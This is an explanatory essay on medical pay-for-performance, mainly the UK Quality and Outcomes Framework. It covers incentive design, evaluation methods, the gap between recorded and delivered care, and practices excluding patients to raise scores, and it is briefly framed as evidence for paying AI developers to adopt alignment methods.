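# Pay-for-performance in medicine, and what payment and regulation could do for the adoption of AI alignment methods

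## How payment is tied to medical practice, and how its effect is measured

Under pay-for-performance, part of what doctors and hospitals are paid depends on their scores on stated measures of quality, such as the share of diabetic patients whose feet a nurse examined in the past year. Americans often use a wider term, value-based payment, which also covers payment based on cost. Naci and Soumerai (2016), in *History Bias, Study Design, and the Unfulfilled Promise of Pay-for-Performance Policies*, list the United States, Canada, Germany, Israel, New Zealand, Taiwan and the United Kingdom among the countries that have spent billions of dollars on pay-for-performance. One of the largest schemes is the UK's Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), which began paying the National Health Service's general practices (family doctors' clinics) in April 2004.

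Pay-for-performance schemes all respond to the complaint that doctors often fail to do what research shows to work. Adults in the United States got only 55% of recommended care in 1998–2000, a figure cited in *Self reported receipt of care consistent with 32 quality indicators*, and the rate had barely moved years later, according to *A randomized matched-pairs study of feasibility, acceptability, and effectiveness of systems consultation*. A common estimate, given in *Evidence-based intervention sustainability strategies*, is that only 14% of research results reach ordinary practice, and that they take 17 years to do so. *Barriers and enablers to general practitioner referral of older adults* instead gives 17 years as the median delay for the 20 to 50% of practices that are ever adopted, so the figure is best read as a rough sign that the delay is long. The usual explanations are too little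 training and time, missing equipment, no feedback to doctors on their own results and, on the Institute of Medicine's list in *Developing a framework to guide the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices*, poor dissemination and a lack of national standards. Payers tried guidelines, teaching and feedback first, with mixed results. According to Roland and Olesen, good care depends on the professionalism of doctors, but professionalism had not proved enough, so payers turned to money.

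### The older ways of paying a doctor

Pay-for-performance is nearly always added to an older form of payment. Under fee-for-service, the doctor earns a sum for each consultation, test or operation. Under capitation, the doctor earns a fixed sum per enrolled patient per month or year, however much care the patient needs. A salary pays the doctor for time worked.

Each form of payment has its own fault, and Roland and Dudley (2015), in *How Financial and Reputational Incentives Can Be Used to Improve Medical Care*, report that all of these faults occur regularly. Fee-for-service lets supply grow with demand, but it also pays for needless services and short visits. Capitation holds down costs and suits preventive care, but doctors profit by doing less for each patient and by enrolling the healthiest. Salary removes most of the incentive to overtreat, but also the incentive to see additional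 patients.

Roland and Dudley also describe laboratory experiments on how payment affects care. Subjects decided how many services to give imaginary patients, knowing the best number for each, and in some versions a real health charity lost money whenever they departed from it. Medical students provided too many services under fee-for-service and too few under capitation. In one experiment, a bonus for choosing the best number reduced overprovision. Practising physicians, who took part in their own offices for stakes four times as large, pursued income much less than students did, though they may also have cared more about how they appeared to others.

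None of these forms pays for health itself. Around 1900, however, the physician to the royal court of Siam earned a fixed fee for every day that the royal family was well. *Paying for prevention in clinical practice* describes this arrangement and explains why it never became general. Health has many causes besides the doctor, so doctors paid this way would look for patients who were going to do well anyway.

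A bonus does not remove the incentives of the payment system it is added to. Roland and Dudley conclude from the reviews that pay-for-performance usually gives some push towards the target, but that other forces, most likely the basic payment system, can weaken or overwhelm it. For example, a bonus for avoiding unnecessary scans competes with the fee paid for each scan.

### The parts of a contract

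Two schemes called pay-for-performance may have little in common. *A reporting framework for describing and a typology for categorizing and analyzing* (Ogundeji, Sheldon and Maynard, 2018) identifies nine features on which such schemes differ, a few of which matter most.

One design choice is who gets the money. A clinic or hospital can spend a bonus on staff and equipment, and its managers can change how everyone works. But if ten doctors share a reward for a joint score, each has some reason to leave the work to the others. Paying doctors individually avoids this problem but may lead them to compete instead of sharing what they know.

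The indicator is the measure on which payment depends, usually the share of eligible patients who received a given item of care. A process indicator counts something done to or for the patient, such as the foot examination. An intermediate outcome is a bodily measurement that predicts health, such as controlled blood pressure. An outcome indicator counts what patients ultimately care about, such as survival or avoiding a stroke. Doctors have less control over indicators that are closer to health. A doctor decides whether to take a blood pressure, has some influence over whether it falls, and can do little about whether a particular patient lives to eighty. Payers mostly use process indicators. Of 41 schemes in *How are pay-for-performance schemes in healthcare designed in low- and middle-income countries?*, 27 paid for quality of process and 7 for health outcomes.

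Payers can set absolute or relative targets. A single absolute target, say 70% of patients with a recorded blood pressure, gives a practice already at 75% no incentive to improve, and one at 40% little hope of being paid. Steps at 60, 70 and 80%, or a payment for each patient treated, keep the reward within reach of more practices. A relative target pays according to rank, for example to the top quarter of hospitals. This makes the payer's bill predictable, but a hospital can improve a great deal and still get nothing because others improved more. Roland and Dudley report that absolute payments usually work better than relative ones. Some payers reward improvement as well as achievement because, as *Performance-based payment models and value-based health care* notes, payment for achievement alone tends to favour providers that start with more capacity.

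The payer can offer a bonus or threaten a penalty. People generally dislike a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, so a penalty should change their behaviour more than a bonus of the same size, and it costs the payer less. Ogundeji and colleagues add that fines can anger clinicians who already want to do good work. Roland and Dudley see some evidence that penalties also cause more unintended behaviour, especially where doctors think the measure is beyond their control. Only one of the 41 schemes in poorer countries used penalties.

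Finally, schemes differ in the size of the incentive, which can be compared across schemes only as a share of income. Ogundeji and colleagues call an incentive small below 5% of usual pay, medium from 5 to 10% and large above 10%. They admit that the cut-offs are arbitrary, though most schemes below 5% had no statistically significant effect. According to *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), the QOF at its start supplied 20–25% of a practice's income, which is very large by international standards. Larger payments may not always lead to more effort, because some doctors may aim for a certain income and ease off once they reach it.

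### Measured and unmeasured work

A payer can only pay for what it can measure, however well it chooses these terms. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when a worker has several duties and the employer can measure only some of them. They started from a dispute about tying teachers' pay to test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill what the tests covered and stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

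Suppose a doctor has 10 hours to divide between work that the payer measures, such as blood pressure checks, and work that it does not, such as listening to a patient whose problem no indicator covers. She values each kind of work at a weight times the square root of the hours she gives it, so each further hour adds less than the one before. She chooses the number of measured hours, *m*, to maximize *a*√*m* + *b*√(10 − *m*), where *a* is the weight on measured work and *b* the weight on unmeasured work. The best ratio of measured to unmeasured hours is *a*² to *b*². With equal weights, she spends 5 hours on each. A bonus that doubles the weight on measured work makes the ratio 4 to 1, so she spends 8 hours on measured work and 2 on unmeasured work.

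Suppose that patients in fact benefit equally from both kinds of work. The benefit from measured work then rises by 26%, and the benefit from unmeasured work falls by 37%, so the total falls by about 5%. The payer's figures show only the rise. Longer hours would hardly help, because at these weights she would have to work 25 hours to spend 5 on unmeasured work, as she did before.

The result depends on the two kinds of work competing for her time. Holmstrom and Milgrom's algebra makes the condition exact. If the employer can measure the first task without error and the second not at all, the best bonus on the first is

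B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

where B₁ and B₂ are the worth to the employer of a little more effort on each task, C₁₂ is how much effort on one raises the cost to the worker of effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the second task's cost rises with its own amount. When the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should fall below the task's true worth, possibly to zero. When they help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger than that worth. A diabetes check in which the patient also mentions chest pain would be a small example of the second case.

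Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is the best contract when the job is worthless without an unmeasured task and the worker can shift attention freely between that task and a measured one. This holds even if the measure is good. The proof assumes that workers do some work willingly for its own sake, which seems fair for doctors. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the tasks into separate jobs. A nurse who does only diabetes checks can work for a bonus with less harm than a doctor who sees every kind of patient.

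*Self reported receipt of care consistent with 32 quality indicators* reports that English practices achieved 83% on the QOF's measures, while care for osteoarthritis and depression, which were outside the scheme, scored 36%. Payment did not necessarily cause this gap, because payers tend to pick conditions for which doctors already agree on what to do, and the gap may be older than the payment.

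### Whether money weakens motivation

Crowding out can mean the loss of unpaid work just described, which can happen without any change in what the doctor wants. It can also mean that the doctor loses the wish to do good work because someone has started paying for it.

The second idea comes from psychology, where experimenters test it by rewarding one group for an activity people already enjoy, stopping the reward, and checking whether the group then does less of it than people who were never rewarded. Early studies, using puzzles and nursery children's drawing, found that it did. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* (Promberger and Marteau, 2013) reports that two later meta-analyses, of 124 and 128 studies, reached opposite conclusions about how general the effect is, largely because they included different studies. Rewards do not have this effect on dull tasks. Economists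 have also found the effect outside the laboratory. In one survey, acceptance of a nearby nuclear waste store fell from about 50% to about 25% when the question included compensation.

Promberger and Marteau found no evidence that payment crowds out people's own motivation for health behaviour. They looked at patients paid to stop smoking, lose weight or go to the gym, who were doing little of this to start with. Most doctors, by contrast, presumably want to treat patients well before anyone offers a bonus. That difference seems to matter, so the finding is less reassuring about bonuses for doctors than it first appears.

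*The Theory of Value‐Based Payment Incentives and Their Application to Health Care* gives a more direct reply. It argues that whether money displaces motivation depends on whether the doctor's income and the patient's benefit conflict, and that payment for value makes them rise together. That holds only as far as the score tracks the benefit, and the example of the doctor with 10 hours shows how it can fail to. On the other side, *Performance-based payment models and value-based health care* treats box-ticking and gaming (raising the score without the improvement it is meant to show) as signs of crowding out. Yet a doctor whose motives never changed could do both for the money. A better test would be the psychologists' comparison, applied to doctors after payment stops and similar doctors who never received it. Until such evidence exists, crowding out of motivation in medicine is only a reasonable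 hypothesis.

### Separating the effect of payment from the trend

The simplest way to judge a scheme is to compare scores from before and after it began, but this usually gives the wrong answer because medicine also changes for other reasons. In one sample of British practices, 47% of patients met a cholesterol target in April 2004, when QOF payment started, and 71% did two years later. Naci and Soumerai use this case to show how little such figures establish. Without data from before April 2004, nobody can tell how fast the share was already rising.

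The pre-incentive trend, the rate at which an indicator was improving before payment began, can account for the whole apparent effect of payment. Naci and Soumerai reproduce monthly figures from a study by Serumaga and colleagues on the percentage of patients starting drugs for high blood pressure. The monthly average rose from 9.2% in 2003 to 10.3% in 2005, a gain of 1.1 points across the start of the QOF. But it had risen 1.3 points in the previous two years, from 8.0% in 2001. Had that trend continued, the average would have reached about 10.5% in 2005, so payment seems to have added nothing.

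An interrupted time series does this calculation properly. The analyst fits a line to the readings before the change, extends it, and measures how far the later readings depart from it, allowing for a sudden jump and a change of slope. The estimated effect at three years is the jump plus three times the yearly change in slope. Ho and colleagues required at least three readings on each side. The method assumes that the old trend would have continued, which may not be true. Some practices improved early because they knew the QOF's indicators a year ahead. Performance near its maximum also has little room to improve, which is called the ceiling effect. An indicator at 90% and rising 5 points a year would be projected to reach 105% in three years, so any real practice would fall short of the prediction. Ho and colleagues declined to give three-year estimates in such cases.

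Difference-in-differences subtracts the change among providers outside a scheme from the change among those inside it, which helps to separate the scheme's effect from the effects of other changes at the same time. The figures below, again from Naci and Soumerai, are deaths within 30 days at American hospitals in and out of a bonus scheme that began in late 2003. Each figure is an average of four quarters.

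| | 2002 | 2009 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals in the scheme | 13.1% | 11.7% | −1.4 points |
| Other hospitals | 13.1% | 11.6% | −1.5 points |

The change under the scheme was 0.1 of a point worse than the change in the comparison group, although the first row alone suggests that the scheme saved lives. This comparison assumes that both groups would have changed in parallel without the scheme. That assumption is weakest when providers volunteer, because keen hospitals may already have been improving faster. Six of the seven studies in Cochrane's systematic review *The effect of financial incentives on the quality of health care* found modest gains on some measures, but none of the seven dealt with this kind of self-selection.

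Some researchers combine the two designs. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compares the trend in Scotland, which dropped the QOF in 2016, with the trend in England, which kept it. Random allocation gives even stronger evidence. In an American trial that Naci and Soumerai describe, physicians could earn up to $1,024 for each patient who reached a cholesterol target. Their patients' LDL cholesterol fell by 27.9 mg/dL, which a before-and-after study could have attributed to the payments. But it also fell by 25.1 mg/dL among patients of physicians who were not offered the payments, and the difference was not statistically significant.

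Naci and Soumerai's conclusion that pay-for-performance does not work is stronger than the evidence supports. Ho and colleagues measured change against the pre-incentive trend and found first-year gains on 74 of the 83 QOF indicators for which they had an estimate.

### Recorded quality and delivered care

Even a perfect study design measures only what the records contain, and recorded quality can change without any change in the care patients actually get. Some indicators make this more likely. One of the original QOF smoking indicators, quoted in *Do financial incentives for delivering health promotion counselling work?*, paid for patients "whose notes contain a record" that someone had offered advice on stopping.

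Szatkowski, McNeill and colleagues (2011), in *A comparison of patient recall of smoking cessation advice*, checked medical records of such advice against patients' memories. The share of adult patients whose notes recorded advice in the past year rose from 1.2% in 2000 to 10.9% in 2009, mostly between 2003 and 2005. The share who recalled advice, estimated from large postal surveys, rose from 6.6% in 2004 to 8.3% in 2008. Prescriptions for nicotine replacement, which the QOF did not reward, did not rise along with the recorded advice. Doctors may have begun writing down advice they had always given, since an older study found advice recorded for only 31% of the patients who remembered receiving it. They may also have recorded passing remarks, or offers that patients refused. The surveys are also imperfect, since fewer than half of those asked replied, but the reply rate hardly changed between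 2004 and 2005, when the gap between recorded and recalled advice opened.

Intermediate outcomes have the same weakness, though it is less obvious. The QOF counted a missing reading as a missed target. Suppose that 70 of a practice's 100 patients with high blood pressure have it under control. If staff record readings for a representative 60 of the 100, the practice scores 42%. Recording a representative 90 raises the score to 63% without changing anyone's blood pressure. Ho and colleagues therefore urge payers to judge schemes by independent measurement where they can, rather than by the data providers submit to get paid.

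An alignment method is a technique meant to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, or to check that it does. Anyone who wanted to use payments or fines to get AI developers to adopt such methods would have to settle the same terms as in a medical pay-for-performance scheme: an indicator, a target, a recipient and a sum. Two decades of medical schemes provide evidence on whether such contracts change the work or mainly its documentation, and on how a payer could tell.

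## The Quality and Outcomes Framework: the contract and what changed after 2004

According to *The Effects of Pay for Performance on Disparities*, most British general practitioners (GPs) before 2004 earned much of their income from capitation, which did not reward quality. *The role of the Quality and Outcomes Framework* (Forbes, Marchand and colleagues, 2017) reports that general practice at the time also suffered from years of underinvestment compared with the rest of the health service, low morale, and quality that varied widely between practices.

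Ho and colleagues describe the 2004 contract as a bargain in which practices would deliver better care in return for more income. Both sides thought the extra income was necessary to recruit and keep GPs. The QOF was therefore both a pay rise and a quality scheme, and it could have succeeded as one and failed as the other. Campbell, Reeves and colleagues (2007), in *Quality of primary care in England*, put the investment at $3.2 billion. Participation was voluntary, but nearly 99% of practices in England took part.

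Ho and colleagues put the original number of indicators above 150. Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, give 146, of which 76 were clinical and 70 concerned the practice's organisation and patients' experience. Of the clinical indicators, 10 paid for keeping a register of patients with a condition, 56 measured processes of care and 10 measured intermediate outcomes. The designers chose so many partly to stop doctors from concentrating on a few rewarded tasks, the danger described in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

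Each indicator was worth a number of points. *Ethnic Disparities in Diabetes Management and Pay-for-Performance in the UK* gives the original total as 1,050, with 99 for diabetes. Half of the diabetes points went to treatment targets, including 17 for blood pressure at or below 145/85. The rest went to 14 process measures, such as 3 points for recording whether the patient smoked.

### How a score becomes a payment

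A practice earns points on an indicator according to where its score falls between a lower and an upper threshold:

points earned = (score − lower threshold) ÷ (upper threshold − lower threshold) × points available

Suppose an indicator carries 10 points and has thresholds of 40% and 90%. A practice that treats 70% of its eligible patients is three-fifths of the way from 40% to 90%, so it earns 6 points. It would earn nothing at 40% or below and all 10 points at 90% or above.

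In 2007 a point was worth £125, so those 6 points would have brought in £750 before adjustment. The 71st patient would have added a fifth of a point, or £25, and the 91st would have added nothing. With 1,000 points then available, a practice could earn at most about £31,000 per physician.

The payer adjusts the value of a point for the size of the practice's list and for how common the disease is among its patients. Without these adjustments, a practice with 200 diabetic patients would earn the same for a score of 70% as a practice with 100, despite doing twice the work. Practices may also remove some patients from the denominator through exception reporting.

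Doran and colleagues report that most practices passed the upper threshold on most indicators in the first year, after which they had no financial reason to improve further on those indicators. Doctors widely supported the indicators, which helped the scheme start smoothly but also meant that many practices were already close to the target.

### Recorded quality compared with the earlier trend

The fullest evidence on the effect of introducing payment comes from Ho and colleagues. They searched five databases for studies published between January 2004 and September 2024 and found 30 that measured quality in the same way before and after payment began or ended. Eleven of these had enough measurements to estimate how far quality departed from its pre-incentive trend. Where a study did not include this estimate, Ho and colleagues calculated it from the published data, using software to read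 values off graphs for five studies. They reported the median and spread of the results rather than a pooled average because they doubted that such different indicators shared a single true effect.

One year after payment began, the median indicator stood 6.1 percentage points above its trend, and the middle half of the 83 indicators lay between 1.9 and 14.6 points above. By the third year the median gain was 0.7 points, and only 40 of the 72 indicators that they could still estimate were above trend at all. The results differed a good deal by type of indicator:

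| Type of indicator | Number at one year | Median change from trend, one year | Median change from trend, three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple process, such as recording blood pressure | 38 | +5.8 | +0.6 |
| Complex process, such as screening diabetic patients' eyes | 16 | +24.3 | +10.1 |
| Intermediate outcome, such as controlled blood pressure | 14 | +2.6 | −0.7 |
| Treatment and immunisation | 15 | +3.8 | +3.2 |
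| Never paid for | 19 | 0.0 | −1.9 |

Payment seems to have been most useful for getting practices to find patients and call them in. Complex processes usually require this because they need a separate appointment, whereas simple ones fit into any consultation. The three-year results for complex processes still varied widely, with the middle half between 2 points below trend and 18 above. Among the treatments, the largest gains were all in flu vaccination.

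The overall median also depends heavily on diabetes, which accounted for 56 of the 83 indicators. The diabetes median was 0.7 points below trend at three years, while the 12 indicators for conditions other than diabetes and cardiovascular disease were 8.7 points above trend.

Practices improved most on the indicators where they had scored lowest. The correlation between an indicator's score in the year before payment and its gain in the first year was −0.77, a strong sign of a ceiling effect. In Doran and colleagues' sample, for example, the share of heart disease patients with a recorded cholesterol test rose from 41.0% in 2000–01 to 62.2% in 2002–03. On that trend it would have reached 83.2% in 2004–05, the first year of payment, and it actually reached 86.6%. The same trend would have given 93.2% in 2006–07, but the actual figure was only 89.1%.

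So payment may mostly have brought forward improvement that was coming anyway, which still has some value. If the gain over trend is about 6 points in the first year, 3 in the second and 1 in the third, practices record about 10 extra yearly checks per 100 eligible patients over three years. That is much less than the first-year gain would lead one to expect, and it is hard to call it a lasting change in how practices work.

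Ho and colleagues give reasons why the estimates could be too low or too high. Quality was already rising in 2004 because of national guidelines, professional education and better patient registers. The ceiling effect might have slowed that rise even without the payments, in which case the estimates understate what payment achieved. However, some of the gain probably came from better record-keeping, especially for the intermediate outcomes.

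The largest gains in Doran and colleagues' study seem to be in record-keeping. Five of the six biggest first-year jumps were in recording whether patients smoked, which is easy, requires little of the patient and is not checked by outsiders. The share of asthma patients with a smoking record rose from 37.4% in 2002–03 to 84.6% in 2004–05. More than half of that rise came in 2003–04, the preparatory year before payment began.

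Better records did not reliably lead to more treatment either. Prescribing for high blood pressure kept to its earlier trend. Another study that Ho and colleagues summarise found the same for heart-protecting drugs in people with serious mental illness, although doctors recorded those patients' risk factors more often. The evidence on diabetes is more favourable. Forbes and colleagues report that the share of newly diagnosed patients who received medication within two years fell by 1.4% a year before 2004 and rose by 1.6% a year afterwards.

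### Care outside the scheme

Doran and colleagues tested whether GPs neglected activities the QOF did not pay for. They followed 653,500 patients of 148 English practices and compared 23 paid activities with 19 unpaid ones. They started from 428 possible indicators and dropped any whose evidence base or coding changed during the period. They left out the preparatory year and extended each activity's trend from 2000–01 to 2002–03 into later years.

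In the first year, 22 of the 23 paid activities were above projection. By the third year, 2006–07, 14 were still above it and 6 had fallen below. The unpaid activities followed their trend in the first year, but by the third they were significantly below it as a group. The shortfall was clearest for tests and measurements, which were 5.6% below projection overall, with seven of the nine activities significantly below.

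Unpaid care kept improving, only more slowly than before, so "neglect" is probably too strong a word. For example, cholesterol testing in patients with narrowed leg arteries, which was unpaid, rose from 30.7% in 2002–03 to 53.7% in 2006–07, below the projected 63.8%. A projection four years ahead from three yearly readings is fragile, particularly when the readings have been rising this steeply. Doran and colleagues tested the method by predicting 2002–03 from the previous two years and found only small errors, but that prediction was only one year ahead. They also had no comparison group, since the whole country began the scheme at once. The 19 never-paid indicators in Ho and colleagues' review come from this same study, so the two results are one piece of evidence.

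But weight recording in patients with osteoarthritis, also unpaid, ended up well above its trend. Ho and colleagues cite other studies in which paying for risk-factor recording or smoking advice in one group of patients improved the same activity in groups outside the scheme. A practice that gets used to weighing its diabetic patients may start weighing everyone. This matches the case in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model where doing one task makes another easier.

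A further study by Campbell's group, published in 2009 and summarised by Ho and colleagues, reviewed case notes at two points before the QOF and two after, and surveyed patients. In the first year, recorded quality rose more than expected for asthma and diabetes but not for heart disease, and none of the three had improved further by the third year. Patients' ratings of continuity (how far they could see the same doctor over time), which no clinical indicator measured, fell by a small but statistically significant amount. A related survey, listed in the scoping review *The impact of remuneration, extrinsic and intrinsic incentives*, found patients less likely in 2007 than in 2003 to report that they could get an appointment with their usual doctor. Their ratings of communication, nursing care, coordination and overall satisfaction did not change significantly.

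In interviews, staff described the same loss of continuity. In the studies covered by that scoping review, they also spoke of consultations with two agendas, the patient's and the QOF's. One likely reason, which Doran and colleagues mention, is that prompts about unmet targets appeared on the doctor's screen during the visit. Nurses took over much of the routine management of long-term conditions, and some staff worried that doctors were losing skills as a result. Team members who got no share of the payments resented being left out, and some staff disliked the constant monitoring.

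Handing the measured work to nurses is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend, but staff still reported giving less attention to patients' own concerns and to care that the framework did not pay for. Interviews cannot show how common this was. But patients and staff agree on continuity, which makes that finding more believable than if only one group had reported it.

### Emergency admissions and deaths

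If the QOF improved care, it should have reduced emergency hospital admissions for the conditions it covered. Harrison and colleagues tested this in 2014 with data from every English practice from 1998 to 2010, and Forbes and colleagues tabulate the results. Total emergency admissions rose by 34%. Until 2003, admissions for conditions covered by the QOF kept pace with admissions for other conditions where good primary care can prevent a hospital stay. By 2010 they were 8% lower than these other preventable admissions and 11% lower than admissions that primary care cannot prevent.

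This is the most encouraging result in the QOF literature, and unlike most of the others it has a comparison group. But coronary heart disease accounted for most of the difference, and other policies and new treatments targeted heart disease in the same years. Ho and colleagues also found that the gap widened from 2.7% in the first year to 7.7% by the third, while recorded care was returning to its earlier trend. The delay in prevention showing up in hospital figures could explain this, but the same pattern would be expected if something other than the payments caused the fall.

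*Patterns of emergency admissions for ambulatory care sensitive conditions* (Santos, Rice and Gravelle, 2020) found that the divergence continued. Between 2004 and 2017, emergency admissions for QOF conditions fell by 20%, while those for all conditions that primary care can manage rose by 4.7%. These figures do not separate the scheme's effect from other causes.

Ryan, Krinsky and Kontopantelis (2016), in *Long-term evidence for the effect of pay-for-performance in primary care on mortality*, studied whether the scheme reduced deaths. No part of the UK was left untreated, so they compared the country with a synthetic UK, a weighted average drawn from 27 other high-income countries without such schemes in primary care. They chose the weights to match the UK's death rate before the scheme began, then checked whether the two rates diverged afterwards. Deaths from the targeted diseases fell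 in both the UK and the comparison countries between 1994 and 2010. After 2004 the UK rate was 3.7 per 100,000 below the synthetic rate, but the difference was not statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from 8.2 below to 0.8 above). The University of York's announcement of the results also reported that mortality from chronic conditions outside the scheme rose by about 12 per 100,000.

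The study rules out a very large effect on deaths, but its confidence interval includes 8.2 fewer deaths per 100,000 people, which would be nearly 5,000 lives a year in a country of 60 million. It therefore does not prove that the QOF saved nobody, although other writers have sometimes reported it that way. One example is a 2016 announcement by the research centre HeRC, titled *New research shows that financially incentivising GPs does not extend life*.

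The same announcement mentions earlier work that found deaths in English localities were related to deprivation but not to local practices' QOF scores. This finding adds little, because nearly all practices scored highly and there was little variation to study. Forbes and colleagues excluded such studies from their review partly for that reason.

Forbes and colleagues call the lack of an effect on deaths surprising, since trials support the treatments behind the indicators. They suggest that treatments work less well in ordinary patients than in selected trial participants, and that income, housing and air quality may affect mortality more than GPs do. A simpler explanation is that the QOF did not change treatment much. If blood pressure control was 2.6 points above trend after a year and back on trend after three, there was little extra treatment that could have prevented deaths.

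### The scheme in 2026/27

The government and GPs both kept to the contract at first but later came to regret it. Ho and colleagues report that the government felt locked into paying for quality that had levelled off. Practice income fell behind inflation, and GPs' problems with morale and recruitment returned. Scotland dropped the QOF in 2016. In October of that year, the head of the NHS in England announced that England would phase it out too, and a few months later the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, called for its suspension. But England kept it, as did Wales and Northern Ireland.

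The scheme is now smaller. By 2017 it supplied 10–15% of an average practice's income, about half of its original share. NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026) lists 43 indicators worth 582 points, of which 437 are clinical and 145 are for public health. Its *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2025/26* (2025) listed 564 points. NHS England's contract letter, printed in the doctors' magazine Pulse, puts the cost of the 18 extra points at about £25 million. If the other points cost the same, the whole scheme costs roughly £800 million a year.

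The first contract was negotiated, but according to the BMA's guide for practices, *Quality and outcomes framework (QOF)* (2026), NHS England imposed the 2026/27 changes after the union's GP committee rejected the offer.

The indicators now focus more on results. Controlling blood pressure carries 140 points, and targets for cholesterol and blood sugar bring the total for intermediate outcomes to 211, or 36% of the scheme. After 2004, indicators of this type changed least relative to their earlier trend. The scheme still rewards some record-keeping, with 25 points for recording whether patients with certain conditions smoke and 12 for recording that smokers were offered help.

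Several of the new indicators count a patient only if a whole set of requirements is met. One, worth 10 points, counts a diabetic patient only if the practice has done all eight recommended checks within the year, including a foot examination and kidney tests. Another, worth 12, counts patients with a common form of heart failure only if they are taking all four recommended types of drug. The thresholds are correspondingly low, at 35–75% for the checks and 20–50% for the drugs. Two other new indicators cover obesity, one for referring patients to weight management programmes and one for discussing and offering medicines. NHS England has taken moderately and severely frail patients out of the targets for high blood pressure, because strict control may do them more harm than good.

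The basic payment rule still dates from 2004. Software extracts the data from practices' records, and NHS England counts achievement on 31 March for the patients registered on that day. Local NHS commissioners can ask to inspect a sample of records, but practices do not routinely have to send further evidence.

The main novelty is payment for improvement, which the QOF had never offered before. It applies to three childhood vaccination indicators worth 18 points each. Their standard thresholds are high because the aim is herd immunity, which protects unvaccinated children once enough others are immune. For the first dose of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine they are 86% and 96%, so a practice in an area with low uptake could work hard all year and earn nothing. From April 2026 NHS England also calculates points for the rise above the practice's own average over the previous two years.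 For this vaccine, payment starts at a rise of 5 percentage points and reaches the full 18 points at a rise of 23. The practice gets whichever result is higher. NHS England gives three examples:

| Practice | Baseline | 2026/27 | Points by standard rule | Points by improvement rule | Points paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 82% | 89% | 5.4 | 2 | 5.4 |
| C | 90% | 96% | 18 | 1 | 18 |

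Practice A would have earned nothing under the old rule. A practice that climbs from 82% to 86% still earns nothing under either rule, and one that climbs from 50% to 73% earns as much as one at 96%, although its area remains far from herd immunity. NHS England accepts this, but it has made each extra percentage point worth less under the improvement rule (1 point rather than 1.8) so that practices already within the standard range still have a reason to stay there.

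The baseline now covers 2024 to 2026, before the rule took effect, so practices had little opportunity to hold their scores down on purpose. If NHS England moves the baseline forward each year, a practice that improves a lot in one year will face a harder target the next.

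## How practices could reach QOF targets without better care

Holding down a baseline would be a slow way to game the QOF. Practices have had quicker ways since 2004, because most clinical indicators are ratios. A practice can raise a ratio by treating more patients, but also by excluding untreated patients from the denominator, leaving them off the list of people with the disease, or choosing which readings to record.

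### Excluding patients

Exception reporting, which England now calls a personalised care adjustment, lets practices exclude patients only on certain grounds. *Doctor behaviour under a pay for performance contract* (Gravelle, Sutton and Ma, 2008) reproduces the nine grounds permitted by the 2005 contract. Some are factual, such as the patient having joined the practice too recently, while others, such as extreme frailty, depend on the doctor's judgement. A practice may also exclude patients who refuse treatment or who do not come for review after three invitations in a year.

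The practice in the earlier example treated 70 of its 100 eligible patients and earned 6 of the 10 points available between thresholds of 40% and 90%. If it excludes 10 of the 30 untreated patients, its score becomes 70 out of 90, or 77.8%, and its points rise to about 7.6. At £125 a point, the increase is worth nearly £200, although the practice has treated nobody new. Without the exclusions, it would have to treat eight more people to earn the same money.

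Martin Roland, who helped devise the rule as an adviser to the 2001–2003 pay negotiations, defends it in *Should doctors be able to exclude patients from pay-for-performance schemes?* (2016). Guidelines do not suit every patient. Strict cholesterol control does nothing for a diabetic dying of lung cancer, and some patients simply do not want a test. Without exclusions, a doctor who respects a refusal loses money and has a reason to remove the patient from the practice's list. Doctors in some American schemes reportedly did this. The risk in Britain may have been smaller. Gravelle and colleagues note that earlier British payments for vaccination and cervical screening allowed no exclusions, and that there are few documented cases of GPs removing patients to reach those targets. They also find the defence odd for indicators that pay only for recording a blood pressure, which can hardly harm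 anyone.

### How many patients practices excluded

In the scheme's first year the median practice in England excluded 6% of patients, and about 1% of practices excluded more than 15%, according to figures Doran and others published in 2006. Exclusion was the strongest predictor of a high score. Each extra 1% of patients excluded was associated with a 0.31% rise in reported achievement. If practices had treated the same share of all their patients, and differed only in how many untreated ones they excluded, the rise would have been around 0.8%, as in the example. If they had treated the same share of suitable patients, and differed only in how many were unsuitable, there would have been no rise. The real figure lies between the two, so it does not show how many of the exclusions were proper.

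Doran's group followed this with a fuller study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. The study estimated that exclusions accounted for 1.5% of the scheme's cost, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Exception reporting improves pay performance benefits* (2008). Gravelle and colleagues put the QOF's payments at about £1 billion in 2005/06, so 1.5% would be some £15 million a year, or £1,500 for each of the UK's 10,000 practices. That includes justified exclusions, so any income from gaming was smaller still. Doran's group concluded that fears of high cost and wide abuse "appear to be unfounded". This seems right on cost, but the evidence on abuse is thinner, because we can learn little from a low average about the few practices with very high rates, and a practice can exclude few patients and still exclude the wrong ones.

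Roland reports that age, sex and social position explained only 2.7% of the variation in exclusion rates. The rest could reflect differences in how practices applied the rules, or illnesses the figures did not capture.

Rates also differed by type of indicator. By 2008/09 the overall median had fallen to 4.5%, but it was 2.7% for indicators that only required a measurement, 5.7% for intermediate outcomes and 10% for treatments. One would expect this pattern if doctors were using clinical judgement, since drugs have side effects and measurements mostly do not, but also if doctors were trying to earn more and treatment targets were the hardest to reach.

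The indicator for beta blockers helps to separate the two explanations. Gravelle and colleagues found that Scottish practices excluded 27.6% of heart disease patients from it, the highest rate for any indicator. Beta blockers slow the heart, and many patients cannot take them. But the upper threshold was only 50%, and 96% of practices had already passed it the year before. Even if every excluded patient is counted as untreated, 54.7% of patients got the drug. Practices had almost nothing to gain from these exclusions, so they probably made most of them for clinical reasons.

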